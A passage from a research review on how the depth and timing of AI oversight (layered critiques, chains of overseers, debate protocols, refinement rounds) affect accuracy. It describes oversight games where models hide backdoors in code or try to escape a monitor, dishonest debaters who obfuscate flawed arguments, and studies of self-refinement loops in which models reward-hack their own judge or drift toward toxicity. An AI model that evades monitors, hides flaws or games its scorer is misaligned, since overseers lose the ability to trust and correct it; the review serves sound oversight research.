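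Part of this leverage came from the model improving its own answers as it critiqued them. In English, the smaller model's second-level critiques were right 64.8% of the time, and the people who read them were right 64.1% of the time, so human review added nothing measurable at that depth. Wen and colleagues describe people as consistently more accurate than the model output they reviewed, but this was true in ten of the twelve comparisons. They report no equal-effort vote for this experiment, so it is unclear whether polling the model several times would have done as well.

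When models reviewed their own work without a human, critiques at all three levels struggled to beat the first answers across a range of models and five public test sets. The team then looked at questions that a model had answered correctly at least once in ten tries, but less than 70% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the first critique raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 24.7% to 40.0%, while the second and third levels scored 34.7% and 37.3%. On competition maths, the same model went from 22.8% to 26.1% with the first critique, then to 26.9% and 27.3% with the second and third. Some of the initial gain may come from how the team chose the questions, because a model that answers a question poorly at first would probably score higher on a second try even without a critique.

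The critic's accuracy depended on what it had read, which helps to explain the plateau. If both answers or critiques from the level below were correct, Qwen2.5 14B was right at least 97% of the time. If only one was correct, it was right 52% to 56% of the time, little better than choosing between them at random. If both were wrong, it was right less than 2% of the time. A stack of critics therefore works much like a vote, and an error that two reviewers share passes through nearly every layer above them. The same problem of hidden errors arises across refinement rounds. However, these were small models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at disagreeing with a wrong consensus.

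### Chains of overseers

In those experiments, a higher critic can still correct a lower critic's mistake. Layers can also form a chain in which every step must succeed. A trusted weak AI oversees a somewhat stronger one, and if that succeeds, the stronger AI becomes the trusted overseer of one that is stronger still. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight. Depth is the number of steps, which is also the number of training generations if each step involves training a new model.

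To measure a single link, they had language models play four games in which one side tries to get around the other's oversight. They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess, and gave each model separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent. With an overseer rated E_G and an opponent rated E_H, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, a 100-point lead gives 64%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. Engels and colleagues then plotted these game ratings against each model's general ability, for which they used its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. They expected curves that are flat for models too weak to play, then rise, then level off when more ability no longer helps. A simple counting game showed this pattern. For the oversight games, they used straight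 lines to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a model 400 points above it in general ability, using the best number of links:

| Game | The overseer's task | Whose rating rises faster with ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers discuss and vote to find a hidden killer | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge chooses between two models arguing for opposite answers | Overseer | 51.7% |
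| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for a fault hidden on purpose in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is much higher than the other results but close to chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The estimates are also extrapolations to a 400-point gap, because the models in the study span only 274 points of general ability, from 1103 to 1377.

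The extrapolation may be too pessimistic for Backdoor Code. More capable models got higher ratings as opponents because more of their backdoors worked, meaning that the program still passed its tests but failed on a chosen input. Their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the reviewer. Once models almost always produce working backdoors, they can't improve further in this way, but their ratings keep rising in the straight-line extrapolation.

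For the chain as a whole, Engels and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each link. In a simplified case, an extra point of general ability adds one point to both game ratings. Let D be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, and let A be the overseer's advantage, the rating lead it would have over an opponent of equal general ability. If n links divide the gap evenly, the chain succeeds with probability

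P(n) = [1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400)]^(−n)

With D = 400 and A = 300, this gives:

| Links | Gap per link | Overseer's rating lead | Success per link | Success of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | −100 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 133 | 167 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Two links work best here. Splitting the gap in half raises the success rate per link enough to make up for needing two successes. Each further split narrows the gap by less but still adds another link that can fail. An overseer with a 300-point lead wins only 85% of the time even against an opponent of equal general ability, so splitting can't raise the success rate per link above 85%. With ten links, the chain succeeds about 13% of the time.

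Longer chains help when the gap is wide and the game favours the overseer. If the overseer has no advantage, no link can succeed more than 50% of the time, and a single link is best. In this example, one link succeeds 9% of the time and two links only 6%. For a very large advantage, Engels and colleagues derive an optimum of about D·ln(10)/400 links, where D is the gap. That is 2.3 for a gap of 400, so two links remain the best choice, and about nine for a gap of 1,500.

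Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the links succeed or fail independently. If both links in the two-link chain succeed 64% of the time, the chain could succeed anywhere from 28% of the time (if the two failures never coincide) to 64% (if they always do). At the low end, it would do worse than a single link. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between links could make errors compound or weaken. Their games can't show which happens, because the overseers were existing models rather than products of an earlier link. A model that passes the first link with an unnoticed flaw might be a poor overseer in the second.

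### Arguments that hide their flaws

Debate can also add layers by breaking a question into smaller ones, until the last is simple enough for a human to judge. Depth here is the number of times the question is broken down. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One model writes the change, and another claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first traces through the function to defend it, and the second disputes a step that calls a library. In the end, they disagree only about which version of the library is in use, which a human can check without understanding the rest of the code.

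The method relies on the critic knowing where the flaw is. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters can tell that there is a flaw, but neither can find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit Beth Barnes with describing the problem in 2020, and note that it arose naturally in experiments.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. A quick test tells both debaters that the number is not prime, so at least one of the ten claims must be false. Finding out which would require factoring the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. The opponent has to guess a range, the dishonest debater divides that range into ten again, and so on. If one claim in ten is false at each level, an opponent who guesses will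 reach a false claim in only one of 100,000 five-round debates. In the others, the human judge sees a true claim at the end and sides with the dishonest debater.

An earlier protocol avoids the problem by giving up this kind of decomposition. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) shows that an honest debater can then win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form humans could judge. For the program, that means documenting how and why every part works.

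Prover-estimator debate keeps the decomposition but changes the critic's task. The prover gives an answer and splits the argument for it into subclaims. The estimator says how likely each subclaim is to be true, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The prover earns a reward for being right, based on how much the estimate changes once the subclaim is split further. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimate.

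In the prime number example, the estimator can give each of the ten subclaims a 90% chance of being true. The protocol asks for joint probabilities, so the estimator can also state that exactly one subclaim is false and doesn't have to concede that the number might be prime. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only 0.1. The prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, so it can't find a subclaim where the estimator is badly wrong, and it gains very little by hiding the flaw.

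The guarantee for honest provers has two main conditions. The prover must be able to answer every subclaim in its own argument correctly, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims have limited effects on the conclusion. If each subclaim is judged wrongly with probability at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρ·ε, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of these favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives ρ = 4.

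A calculation is much less stable, because a single wrong line can make the result wrong. Splitting the forty-line example into forty subclaims, one per line, gives ρ = 40. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mathematical claims may need a different method, such as proofs that a computer can check.

The protocol may reject a correct argument that is too unstable, but catching false arguments does not require stability. For any strategy a dishonest prover uses, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward low, using computation that the paper describes as comparable to the prover's. This guarantee applies to averages over many questions, so the judge can still get individual ones wrong. The paper's current version, from July 2026, corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

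The guarantees also weaken with depth. Over d rounds, an honest prover can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), while one that always gives the wrong answer can expect at most η, which the estimator can reduce by computing more. With ρ = 4, the honest prover's minimum expected reward falls from 1/16 after one round to 1/4,096 after five. To keep η below that reward, the bound on the estimator's computation has to grow about sixteenfold with each extra round. That bound also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small. This still improves on guessing among many subclaims, because the loss per round depends on ρ, which in a stable argument can be much smaller than the number of subclaims.

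There is little evidence so far on whether models can learn to play these roles. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they describe as the first full test of the protocol. They trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long texts. The estimators' accuracy stayed around 60% for the smallest model, and the provers' strategy hardly changed. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had drifted away from the original question, so a correct judgement of the final subclaim would have been weak evidence about the original answer.

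Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not just a result of model size. Their experiment can't establish this because it used only small models, short debates and noisy feedback. It also didn't test hidden flaws, so the theory's main claim remains untested. Even a working protocol would be only part of a safety case. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists several requirements, including a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input.

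### When the layers act

Most of these reviewers look at finished work. The critics in the experiments by Wen and colleagues read complete answers, and the reviewer in Backdoor Code reads a complete program. In prover-estimator debate, the prover commits to an answer before the first round, and later rounds test that answer without changing it. These results concern how the leverage of after-the-fact review changes with depth. They can't be used to calculate an in-loop gap because there is no version in which the same reviewers act earlier.

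In Mafia and Wargames, by contrast, the overseer acts during the game. In Wargames, the monitor and the AI it oversees each submit five actions per simulated month, for five months. But Engels and colleagues had no version in which the monitor waits until the end, and comparing Wargames with Backdoor Code would not isolate the effect of timing because the games also differ in other ways.

Timing could matter a great deal in a chain of overseers, because each link produces the overseer for the next. One can extend the worked example by adding an imaginary audit that detects half of all failures, never raises a false alarm, and allows one repeat. An in-loop audit checks each link before the next begins and repeats only the failed link. An after-the-fact audit checks the completed chain and repeats the whole of it. With the same 400-point gap and 300-point advantage, the chances of success are:

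| Links | No audit | Audit at the end | Audit after each link | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 48% | 48% | 0 |
| 2 | 41% | 53% | 57% | 4 |
| 3 | 38% | 50% | 56% | 6 |
| 4 | 33% | 44% | 52% | 8 |

The gap grows over these depths, though it would eventually shrink because long chains almost always fail under either method. Auditing each link takes more audits, but in the four-link chain it repeats about 0.5 links on average, compared with 1.3 for the audit at the end. The example assumes the audit is equally good at both times. An early audit might do better because it examines a weaker model, while a late one might catch a flaw that shows only in how a model oversees its successor. If the late audit caught three quarters of failures instead of half, it would do better by about 2 points with two links, but still do worse by about 2 points with four.

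## Experiments that add refinement rounds

In this section, depth means the number of refinement rounds. The best-known early experiment is Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023), which uses a draft-criticise-revise loop. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reprints some of the results. With GPT-4, scores rose from 25.4 to 74.6 for dialogue responses and from 27.3 to 36.0 for code optimisation. Gains on reasoning tasks were smaller. The before and after scores for dialogue add up to 100 for all three models, which suggests that they are shares of a head-to-head vote. If so, judges preferred GPT-4's refined reply about three times as often as its first draft, but the scores don't show how many replies were good. The reprinted scores cover only the first and final versions, so they don't show which round produced the gain.

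### Most of the gain comes early

Later experiments recorded scores after each round. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) tests a method that learns where to redirect a model's reasoning. Across six sets of test problems and two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the first of up to three corrections brought most of the gain. The effect of further rounds depended on the rule for accepting a revision. If the system kept a revision only when it raised an internal score, more rounds did not raise test scores and sometimes lowered them slightly. If it always kept the newest version, the smaller model kept improving through round three, while the larger one peaked at round two.

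*Detection Without Correction* (2026) found a similar curve for debates among three agents. GPT-4.1 gained 6.7 points on competition maths in the first round and 1.9 points over the next three. The paper points out that voting could explain the first gain. If two of the three agents reach the right answer independently, a majority vote selects it even if no agent has corrected another. When GPT-4.1 instead reviewed its own answers to hard science questions, its accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.5%.

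In the mathematical model of repeated rounds, a critic with a constant repair rate gains less each round because fewer errors remain, so shrinking gains don't necessarily mean that the critic is getting worse. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) counts repaired and broken answers separately in every round, which makes it easier to check whether the critic has changed.

Gains last longer in some systems that look for new information as they revise. *TableSeek* (2026) describes a system that searches collections of tables for evidence. In *InteracSPARQL* (2025), a model writes database queries and can look up the identifiers it needs. The scores below are hit rates for the first system and F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for the second, both on a scale of 0 to 100:

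| System and model | First draft | 1 round | 5 rounds | Last reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TableSeek*, Qwen3-30B | 20.1 | 30.1 | 38.3 | 39.2 (round 7) |
| *TableSeek*, Qwen3.5-9B | 30.6 | 34.9 | 36.8 | plateau after round 5 |
| *TableSeek*, GLM-Z1 | not given | 20.6 | not given | 22.5 (round 8) |
| *InteracSPARQL*, GPT-4o | not given | 30.7 | 40.2 | 41.7 (up to 10 rounds) |
| *InteracSPARQL*, Qwen-2.5-32B | not given | 22.5 | 32.9 | 35.2 (up to 10 rounds) |

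Qwen3-30B made almost half of its total gain after the first round. It started about 10 points below Qwen3.5-9B, so it had more room to improve. GLM-Z1 gained less than 2 points between rounds 1 and 8, which suggests that letting a model search again is not enough if it rarely does so. For the database queries, a single round fixed simple errors but often left wrong identifiers, and most queries had stopped changing by round 5.

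One explanation is that rereading the same text adds little after the first time, while new information keeps helping. But these studies also differ in their tasks and models, so comparing them gives weak evidence. A better test would vary the outside information within one experiment.

### Less change and less correction

*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash on arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection tasks, in 144 sequences of ten rounds each. In the ungrounded half of the sequences, a model saw only its previous answer and an instruction to improve it without adding new information. In the grounded half, it also received one outside check at round three, such as a single calculation or a factual check, and then resumed revising alone.

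The main measure of change between rounds was normalised edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the next and adjusts for length. A distance of 0 means the texts are identical. In the ungrounded runs, the distance fell by 55% on average, from 0.193 in rounds 1 and 2 to 0.087 in rounds 6 and 7. The drop was 84% for the Claude model, 59% for GPT-4o-mini and 37% for Gemini. Accuracy on the arithmetic and coding tasks stayed flat or fell slightly, so the models were rewording their answers less and less without fixing them. Individual sequences varied a lot, though, and only 9 of GPT-4o-mini's 24 ungrounded sequences met the paper's main criterion for a plateau.

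In the grounded runs, the distance rose from 0.148 at round 2 to 0.190 at round 4, a 28% increase. DeVilling doesn't report how long this recovery lasted and leaves its durability as an open question. The paper calls the rebound transient and says some change continued afterwards, but some change continued in the ungrounded runs too. The paper also gives no accuracy figures for the grounded runs, so it is unclear whether the models corrected their answers after the check or only worked its result into the text.

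Edit distance can't settle this, because a smaller edit doesn't always correct less. In the forty-line calculation, replacing +6x with −6x on line 3 corrects the sign by changing one character, while rewording every line but keeping the wrong sign changes most of the text and corrects nothing. If the answer is already right, a good reviser should leave it alone.

Edits also shrink when people make them. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one saved change, the amount of code changed fell from one save to the next. The decline had the same shape in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools. Programmers can run their code and see what breaks, so shrinking edits are weak evidence that a reviser lacks outside information.

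In a separate experiment, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured test results instead of text. Agents running on Claude Sonnet or Claude Haiku 4.5 had four rounds to fix each of 55 real software issues, and a program ran the project's tests after every round. The paper concludes that later rounds mostly leave the code as it was. However, it bases this on test scores that stayed the same between rounds, and an agent could have rewritten the code without changing its score.

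Between 80% and 95% of the transitions from one round to the next were ties. Many are artificial, because the software stops calling the model once a task passes and fills in the remaining rounds with a perfect score. Ties from rounds that actually ran seem to make up 13% to 21% of all transitions for Sonnet and 52% to 59% for Haiku. When there was still something to fix, the share of rounds that helped fell from 42% to 36% to 22% over the three later rounds for Sonnet, and was about 16%, 7% and 9% for Haiku. At most 2.9% of rounds lowered the score.

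The average gain in a task's best score so far also shrank, from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029 for Sonnet on a scale of 0 to 1. Part of this decline occurs because solved tasks add zeros to the average and the remaining tasks are harder. Of 275 Sonnet runs, 113 could still improve at the first of these rounds and only 49 at the last.

Before each later round of the experiment, the agents received either no information about the previous attempt, the previous code change alone, or the code change plus a list of the tests that still failed. The first condition is close to a placebo because those agents only got another try, so the difference between it and the third condition estimates how much the feedback helps. The team detected no difference, but their test had only an 11% chance of detecting an effect, so it remains unclear whether feedback from failing tests helps more than another try alone.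 They estimate that a reliable comparison would need at least seven times as many tasks.

### Checks in every cycle

Few experiments run for more than ten rounds. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-8B up to 20 cycles on 189 tasks, 63 each in code, maths and truthfulness. Each cycle scores the answer, builds a prompt from the scores and asks for a better answer. The paper calls this recursive self-improvement and treats each cycle as producing a new model, but it describes no retraining between cycles, so the cycles are refinement rounds rather than training generations.

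Every cycle includes three safeguards, each of which can stop the run. The first measures how far the current answer has drifted from the original in meaning, vocabulary, layout and statistical distribution. The second checks explicit constraints, such as whether code is valid, and passes any violations to the model in the next prompt. The third estimates the risk that quality will fall below its earlier peak.

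| Tasks | First score | Final score | Relative gain | Stated gain-to-drift ratio | Average gain ÷ average drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 18.3% | 0.671 | 0.38 |
| Maths | 0.689 | 0.805 | 16.8% | 0.675 | 0.35 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 3.8% | 0.599 | 0.07 |

The percentage gains are relative to the first score, so the 18.3% for code is a rise of about 12 points. The feedback also uses scores that compare each answer with a reference solution. A model revising without reference solutions might gain less.

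Sahoo and colleagues report that the ratio of gain to drift starts near 1, falls to between 0.6 and 0.7 by cycles 2 and 3, and then levels off. They interpret this to mean that later gains take the model further from its intended behaviour. But correcting a wrong program also counts as drift from the original answer, so drift isn't necessarily harmful. The reported ratios are also hard to reproduce, because dividing the average gain by the average drift gives much lower values (last column). An average of individual ratios can differ from a ratio of averages, but the paper does not explain a difference as large as 0.60 against 0.07.

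The paper also contradicts itself about when the process settles, which is a serious problem for a study of depth. One passage puts convergence at 27.5% of tasks but gives the count as 173 of 189, which would be 91.5%. A figure caption states that 72.5% of tasks did not converge within 20 cycles, while the summary table puts convergence at 91.0%. The paper counts 3,780 cycles, exactly 20 per task, although it describes tasks as stopping once they converge, after eight or nine cycles on average. If the lower convergence figure is right, most answers were still changing at cycle 20, whereas the higher one would mean that most had settled by about the middle of the run.

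Sahoo and colleagues argue that a loop without the safeguards would probably drift more, but they did not run one, nor did they run one that applied the safeguards only at the end. The rise from the first score to the final one therefore measures the effect of the whole loop. It can't show how much the safeguards contributed, or whether checking the final answer once would have worked as well.

### What one round passes to the next

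A model that revises its work usually reads the previous draft first, and a bad draft can mislead it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy, averaged over 16 sequences, gradually fell as it refined its answers. When it instead sampled independent solutions and took a majority vote, accuracy rose steadily with more samples. *RefineBench* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 also got worse over five turns of self-refinement. From the second turn on, its reasoning contained much less checking and self-correction.

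Revision can also remove things a draft got right. In *Inference-Time Feedback for Reasoning Controllability in Diffusion Language Models*, Barbour and Zhan (2026) had models write structured scientific plans, criticise them and revise them once. Qwen3-8B included all the required headings in 56% of its first drafts but only 28% of its revisions. Its combined score on smaller formatting rules rose only because the software automatically added any missing end marker.

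In these refinement runs, nobody controlled whether the draft passed to the next round was right or wrong. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Lovish Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, 2025) controlled this in tests of OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems from a difficult maths competition. The model wrote 16 drafts in the first round, 8 in the second and 4 in the third. Each new draft built on two from the previous round, which the model was warned to treat as unverified. In the baseline condition, the experimenters chose these two at random. In the other two, an oracle that knew the right answers passed on only correct drafts, where there were any, or only incorrect ones.

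Passing on only incorrect drafts greatly reduced accuracy for both models, while passing on only correct ones gave higher accuracy than choosing at random. Madaan and colleagues attribute the larger drop for o3-mini to weaker checking of its own work. These results are good evidence that errors left in place damage later work, which is the main premise behind early correction. A real critic would help less than the oracle because it would sometimes pass on wrong drafts and hold back right ones.

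The experiment still doesn't show that the oracle should act early, because it had no condition in which the oracle waits until the last round and then picks from all the model's drafts. Such an oracle would succeed whenever any draft was right, so it might do as well as one that acts early, or better.

Choosing among drafts also helps only if some of them are good, and even then the model may not recognise and use a correct one. Madaan and colleagues gave Gemini an extra round and twice as many first drafts on four questions it usually got wrong. For two of the questions, none of the 32 first drafts was right, and the final answer was wrong in all 16 runs. For each of the other two, three of the 32 first drafts were right. The number of runs with a correct final answer rose from 7 to 10 out of 16 on one of these questions and stayed at 3 on the other.

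The decline in GPT-OSS-20B isn't universal, either. When Madaan and colleagues gave o3-mini the same budget for sequential text, it scored 76.9% with one long chain of reasoning and 81.5% when it repeatedly refined a single answer. With a larger budget, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 90.4% after 17 rounds of refinement. It reached 90.6% when it wrote drafts in parallel, using the same total amount of text but only 39% as much sequential text. The number of rounds is therefore a poor measure of how much computation a method uses.

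### Critic scores that rise while quality falls

Who scores the drafts also matters. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan and colleagues (2024) started with 23 personal essays from college applications. In each of five rounds, a model acting as judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 and wrote comments, and the same model acting as author rewrote it. Human graders then scored every version using the same criteria. Each grader saw at most one version from any sequence of rewrites, so earlier versions couldn't influence their scores.

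With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. It happened without anyone retraining the model or instructing it to deceive the judge. Human graders saw continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation. Ideas, detail and style stopped improving after one round or got worse in the last few.

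A lenient judge would not explain this result, because the same model's scores stayed close to the human ones when it scored the same essays one at a time, without seeing the earlier exchange. Jane Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could see. The judge's scores diverged from the human ones when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and more so with three rounds than with one. When the two saw different numbers of rounds, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

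So seeing more of the process can make a critic less reliable if it shares that history with the generator. A critic that reads only the finished essay might judge it better than one that has followed every draft. That would favour correcting afterwards, but the team used the separate judge only to score essays and never passed its comments to the generator.

*Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Alexander Pan, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes work from around the same time, reports a related effect. When a GPT-4 agent rewrote social media posts over several rounds to make them more engaging, the posts did become more engaging, but they also became more toxic, even when the prompt told the agent to avoid toxicity. In a repeat with Claude 3 models, the problem was worse in larger models, whereas in the essay experiment it was milder for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5. But the social media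 experiment measured a harmful side effect, while the essay experiment measured the quality the judge was meant to score. All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, so the results give little indication of how strongly newer models would be affected.

If the critic that gives feedback also scores the output, its feedback can appear to help more as rounds are added when it is really helping less. Scoring with human graders, tests or reference answers that the generator can't influence avoids this problem.

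### From a curve to leverage and the in-loop gap

A curve over refinement rounds measures the leverage of oversight only if it is compared with results without oversight at the same depth. Many studies instead compare the last round with the first draft, so they attribute to the critic any gains that extra attempts alone would have produced. The choice of baseline can even change whether refinement appears to help or hurt. Refinement beat one long attempt with the same sequential budget for o3-mini, but did worse than a vote among independent attempts for GPT-OSS-20B.

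*Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026) reports that an agent's cumulative success on image tasks rose from about 62% on the first attempt to 70%, 75% and then 79% by the fifth. This measure can't fall, because it counts a task as solved if any attempt so far has succeeded, even if a later attempt would have broken the answer. It therefore assumes a perfect after-the-fact verifier, since in actual use someone would have to recognise the successful attempt. The curve is also much flatter than independent attempts would produce. If each attempt had a separate 62% chance of success, 86% of tasks would be solved after two attempts and 99% after five. The agent evidently failed again on most of the tasks it had failed once.

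Even with a good baseline, a curve of scores by refinement round can't show how much better it is to criticize a model's work between rounds than to wait until the end. Suppose a model scores 60 on its first draft, then 68, 70 and 71 as a critic comments between rounds. In a second run, the model revises twice on its own, and the same critic comments once before the third revision. Early criticism is 5 points better if the second run ends at 66 and 2 points worse if it ends at 73, but the original curve is the same either way.

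The mirror loop experiment could make this comparison with a small change. DeVilling could add a group in which the model receives the same outside check just before the tenth revision instead of at round three, then compare the accuracy of the two groups' final answers. Both groups would make the same number of revisions and receive the same information, so any difference in accuracy would come from the timing of the check.

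## Experiments that change when correction happens

The usual argument for early correction is that errors spread, as when later lines copy the wrong sign on line 3. A model might also make more new mistakes when the preceding text already contains some. An uncorrected line 3 would then raise the error rate on every later line, including lines that don't use line 3.

### Errors left in the history

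*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in a task that needs almost no reasoning. A model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn, it gets one of the words and must add its number to a running total. Of the seven open-weight Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, all but the two smallest got the first turn right nearly every time. Yet by turn 15, even the best model had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

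The error rate also rose as the turns went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so old mistakes carrying forward can't explain the rise. It could come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two effects, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

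Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than at turn 1, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history increased. The paper calls this self-conditioning. It happens possibly because language models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them. Three models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also got worse as errors were added.

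Reasoning models behaved differently. When Qwen3 models wrote out their thinking before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct answers instead of likely text. The software also removes the thinking from earlier turns, which may make each turn more independent. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. If the second explanation is right, earlier errors may still lower accuracy in a long proof or program, where a model has to build on what it has already written.

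The effect probably also occurs outside this artificial task, though the evidence is weaker. From written descriptions of failed agent runs, the team estimated that something similar happened in 20% of failures on a test of general assistants, 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a test of household tasks. However, an agent may also repeat a mistake because it can't solve the task.

The team also tried a form of in-loop oversight in which the model rechecks its previous total at every turn. This helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks used up the space available for text, so accuracy later collapsed more sharply than without them. Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the recheck. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better, but this suits only tasks where the latest total contains everything the model needs.

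A perfect in-loop overseer would leave a model with the correct history, while an overseer that waits would leave it with the faulty one. The experiment therefore supports the premise behind early correction for up to 100 turns. It doesn't compare early with late correction, because a late overseer can also delete everything from the first error onwards and have the model continue from there. Self-conditioning affects this repair only if the model can still see its faulty work. The model does, however, have to redo the deleted work.

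### The cost of going back

The equation checker that Elimelech and colleagues built runs on an ordinary processor while the model continues to write. Each check takes about 22 to 25 milliseconds, so the model has written very little text that must be deleted beyond the faulty line by the time a check fails. The deleted text averaged between 1.4 and 15.6 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer across all answers, depending on the model. The software allows at most three such corrections per problem.

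Answers became 6% to 7% longer overall, mostly because the models reworked the flagged steps. For the largest model, the average rose by 200 tokens, from 3,320 to 3,520. The checker intervened in 53% of that model's answers. Completely rewriting the same share of answers would add about 1,760 tokens per answer on average, almost nine times the actual increase. Restarting from the faulty line would add fewer tokens than a full rewrite, and how many fewer would depend on how early the line came.

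So even if late correction were just as accurate, early correction would take less compute here. The saving should grow with the length of the solution, because a longer solution usually has more text after the error. But Elimelech and colleagues did not break down their results by length. They also had no late-correction condition, so they could not measure the saving or the in-loop gap in accuracy.

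The gains came almost entirely from answers that the checker flagged. Accuracy on these was 6.0 to 10.2 points higher with live checking than without it, while accuracy on unflagged answers hardly changed. This is good evidence that the interventions helped, because the team applied the same detection rule to answers produced with and without live checking, and it flagged nearly the same share of each.

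It is less clear why they helped. For the largest model, about 82% of the net gain came from problems that it solved in one to three of four unchecked attempts. Since the model could already solve these problems sometimes, a general prompt to redo the step might have been enough. A placebo condition, with the same prompt but without the two values that disagree, would show how much the checker's information contributed.

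### Models that revise while they write

In the equation study, an outside program decides when to interrupt. Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, instead trained models to decide when to revise. Their method, PASR, has the model mark passages in its reasoning where it revises earlier text and then continue from the revised version.

The training compares each answer with several ordinary answers to the same question. The reward for revising is 1 if the model's answer is clearly more accurate than their average, −1 if it is clearly less accurate, and −0.5 if there is little difference. The −0.5 penalty discourages pointless revision. The model also receives rewards for accuracy and for following the format.

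The study is unusual in including several methods that revise finished answers. These are some of the average scores on ten sets of test questions for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | When it revises | Trained to revise? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | – | No | 55.9 |
| PASR instructions only | During writing | No | 40.2 |
| Self-Refine | Afterwards | No | 57.5 |
| PASR | During writing | Yes | 61.7 |
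| PTR, trained on improved answers | Afterwards | Yes | 61.6 |
| SCoRe, trained by reinforcement learning | Afterwards | Yes | 48.2 |
| Self-Refine with the correct answers | Afterwards | No | 62.3 |

PASR, which revises during writing, beats Self-Refine, which revises afterwards, by 4.2 points, but only PASR was trained. When neither method is trained, revising during writing scores 17.3 points lower. When both methods are trained, PASR ties with PTR and beats SCoRe by 13.5 points, though SCoRe is a weak baseline because it scored below the model that didn't revise at all. The gap between revising during and after writing therefore depends far more on which methods are compared than on any consistent effect of timing.

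For the newer Qwen3-8B, Han and colleagues report that PASR improved accuracy by 8.2% over no revision while using 41.6% fewer tokens. PASR scored higher than Self-Refine (65.0) but lower than Self-Refine with access to the correct answers (72.8). PTR scored 54.5, so it did not tie with PASR on this model as it had before.

The reviser's access to information can also affect the score. Giving Self-Refine's reviser the correct answers, without changing when it revised, raised the score by 4.8 points for the older model and 7.8 for the newer one. Even the smaller gain exceeds PASR's 4.2-point lead over ordinary Self-Refine.

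### Checking during an agent's run or at its end

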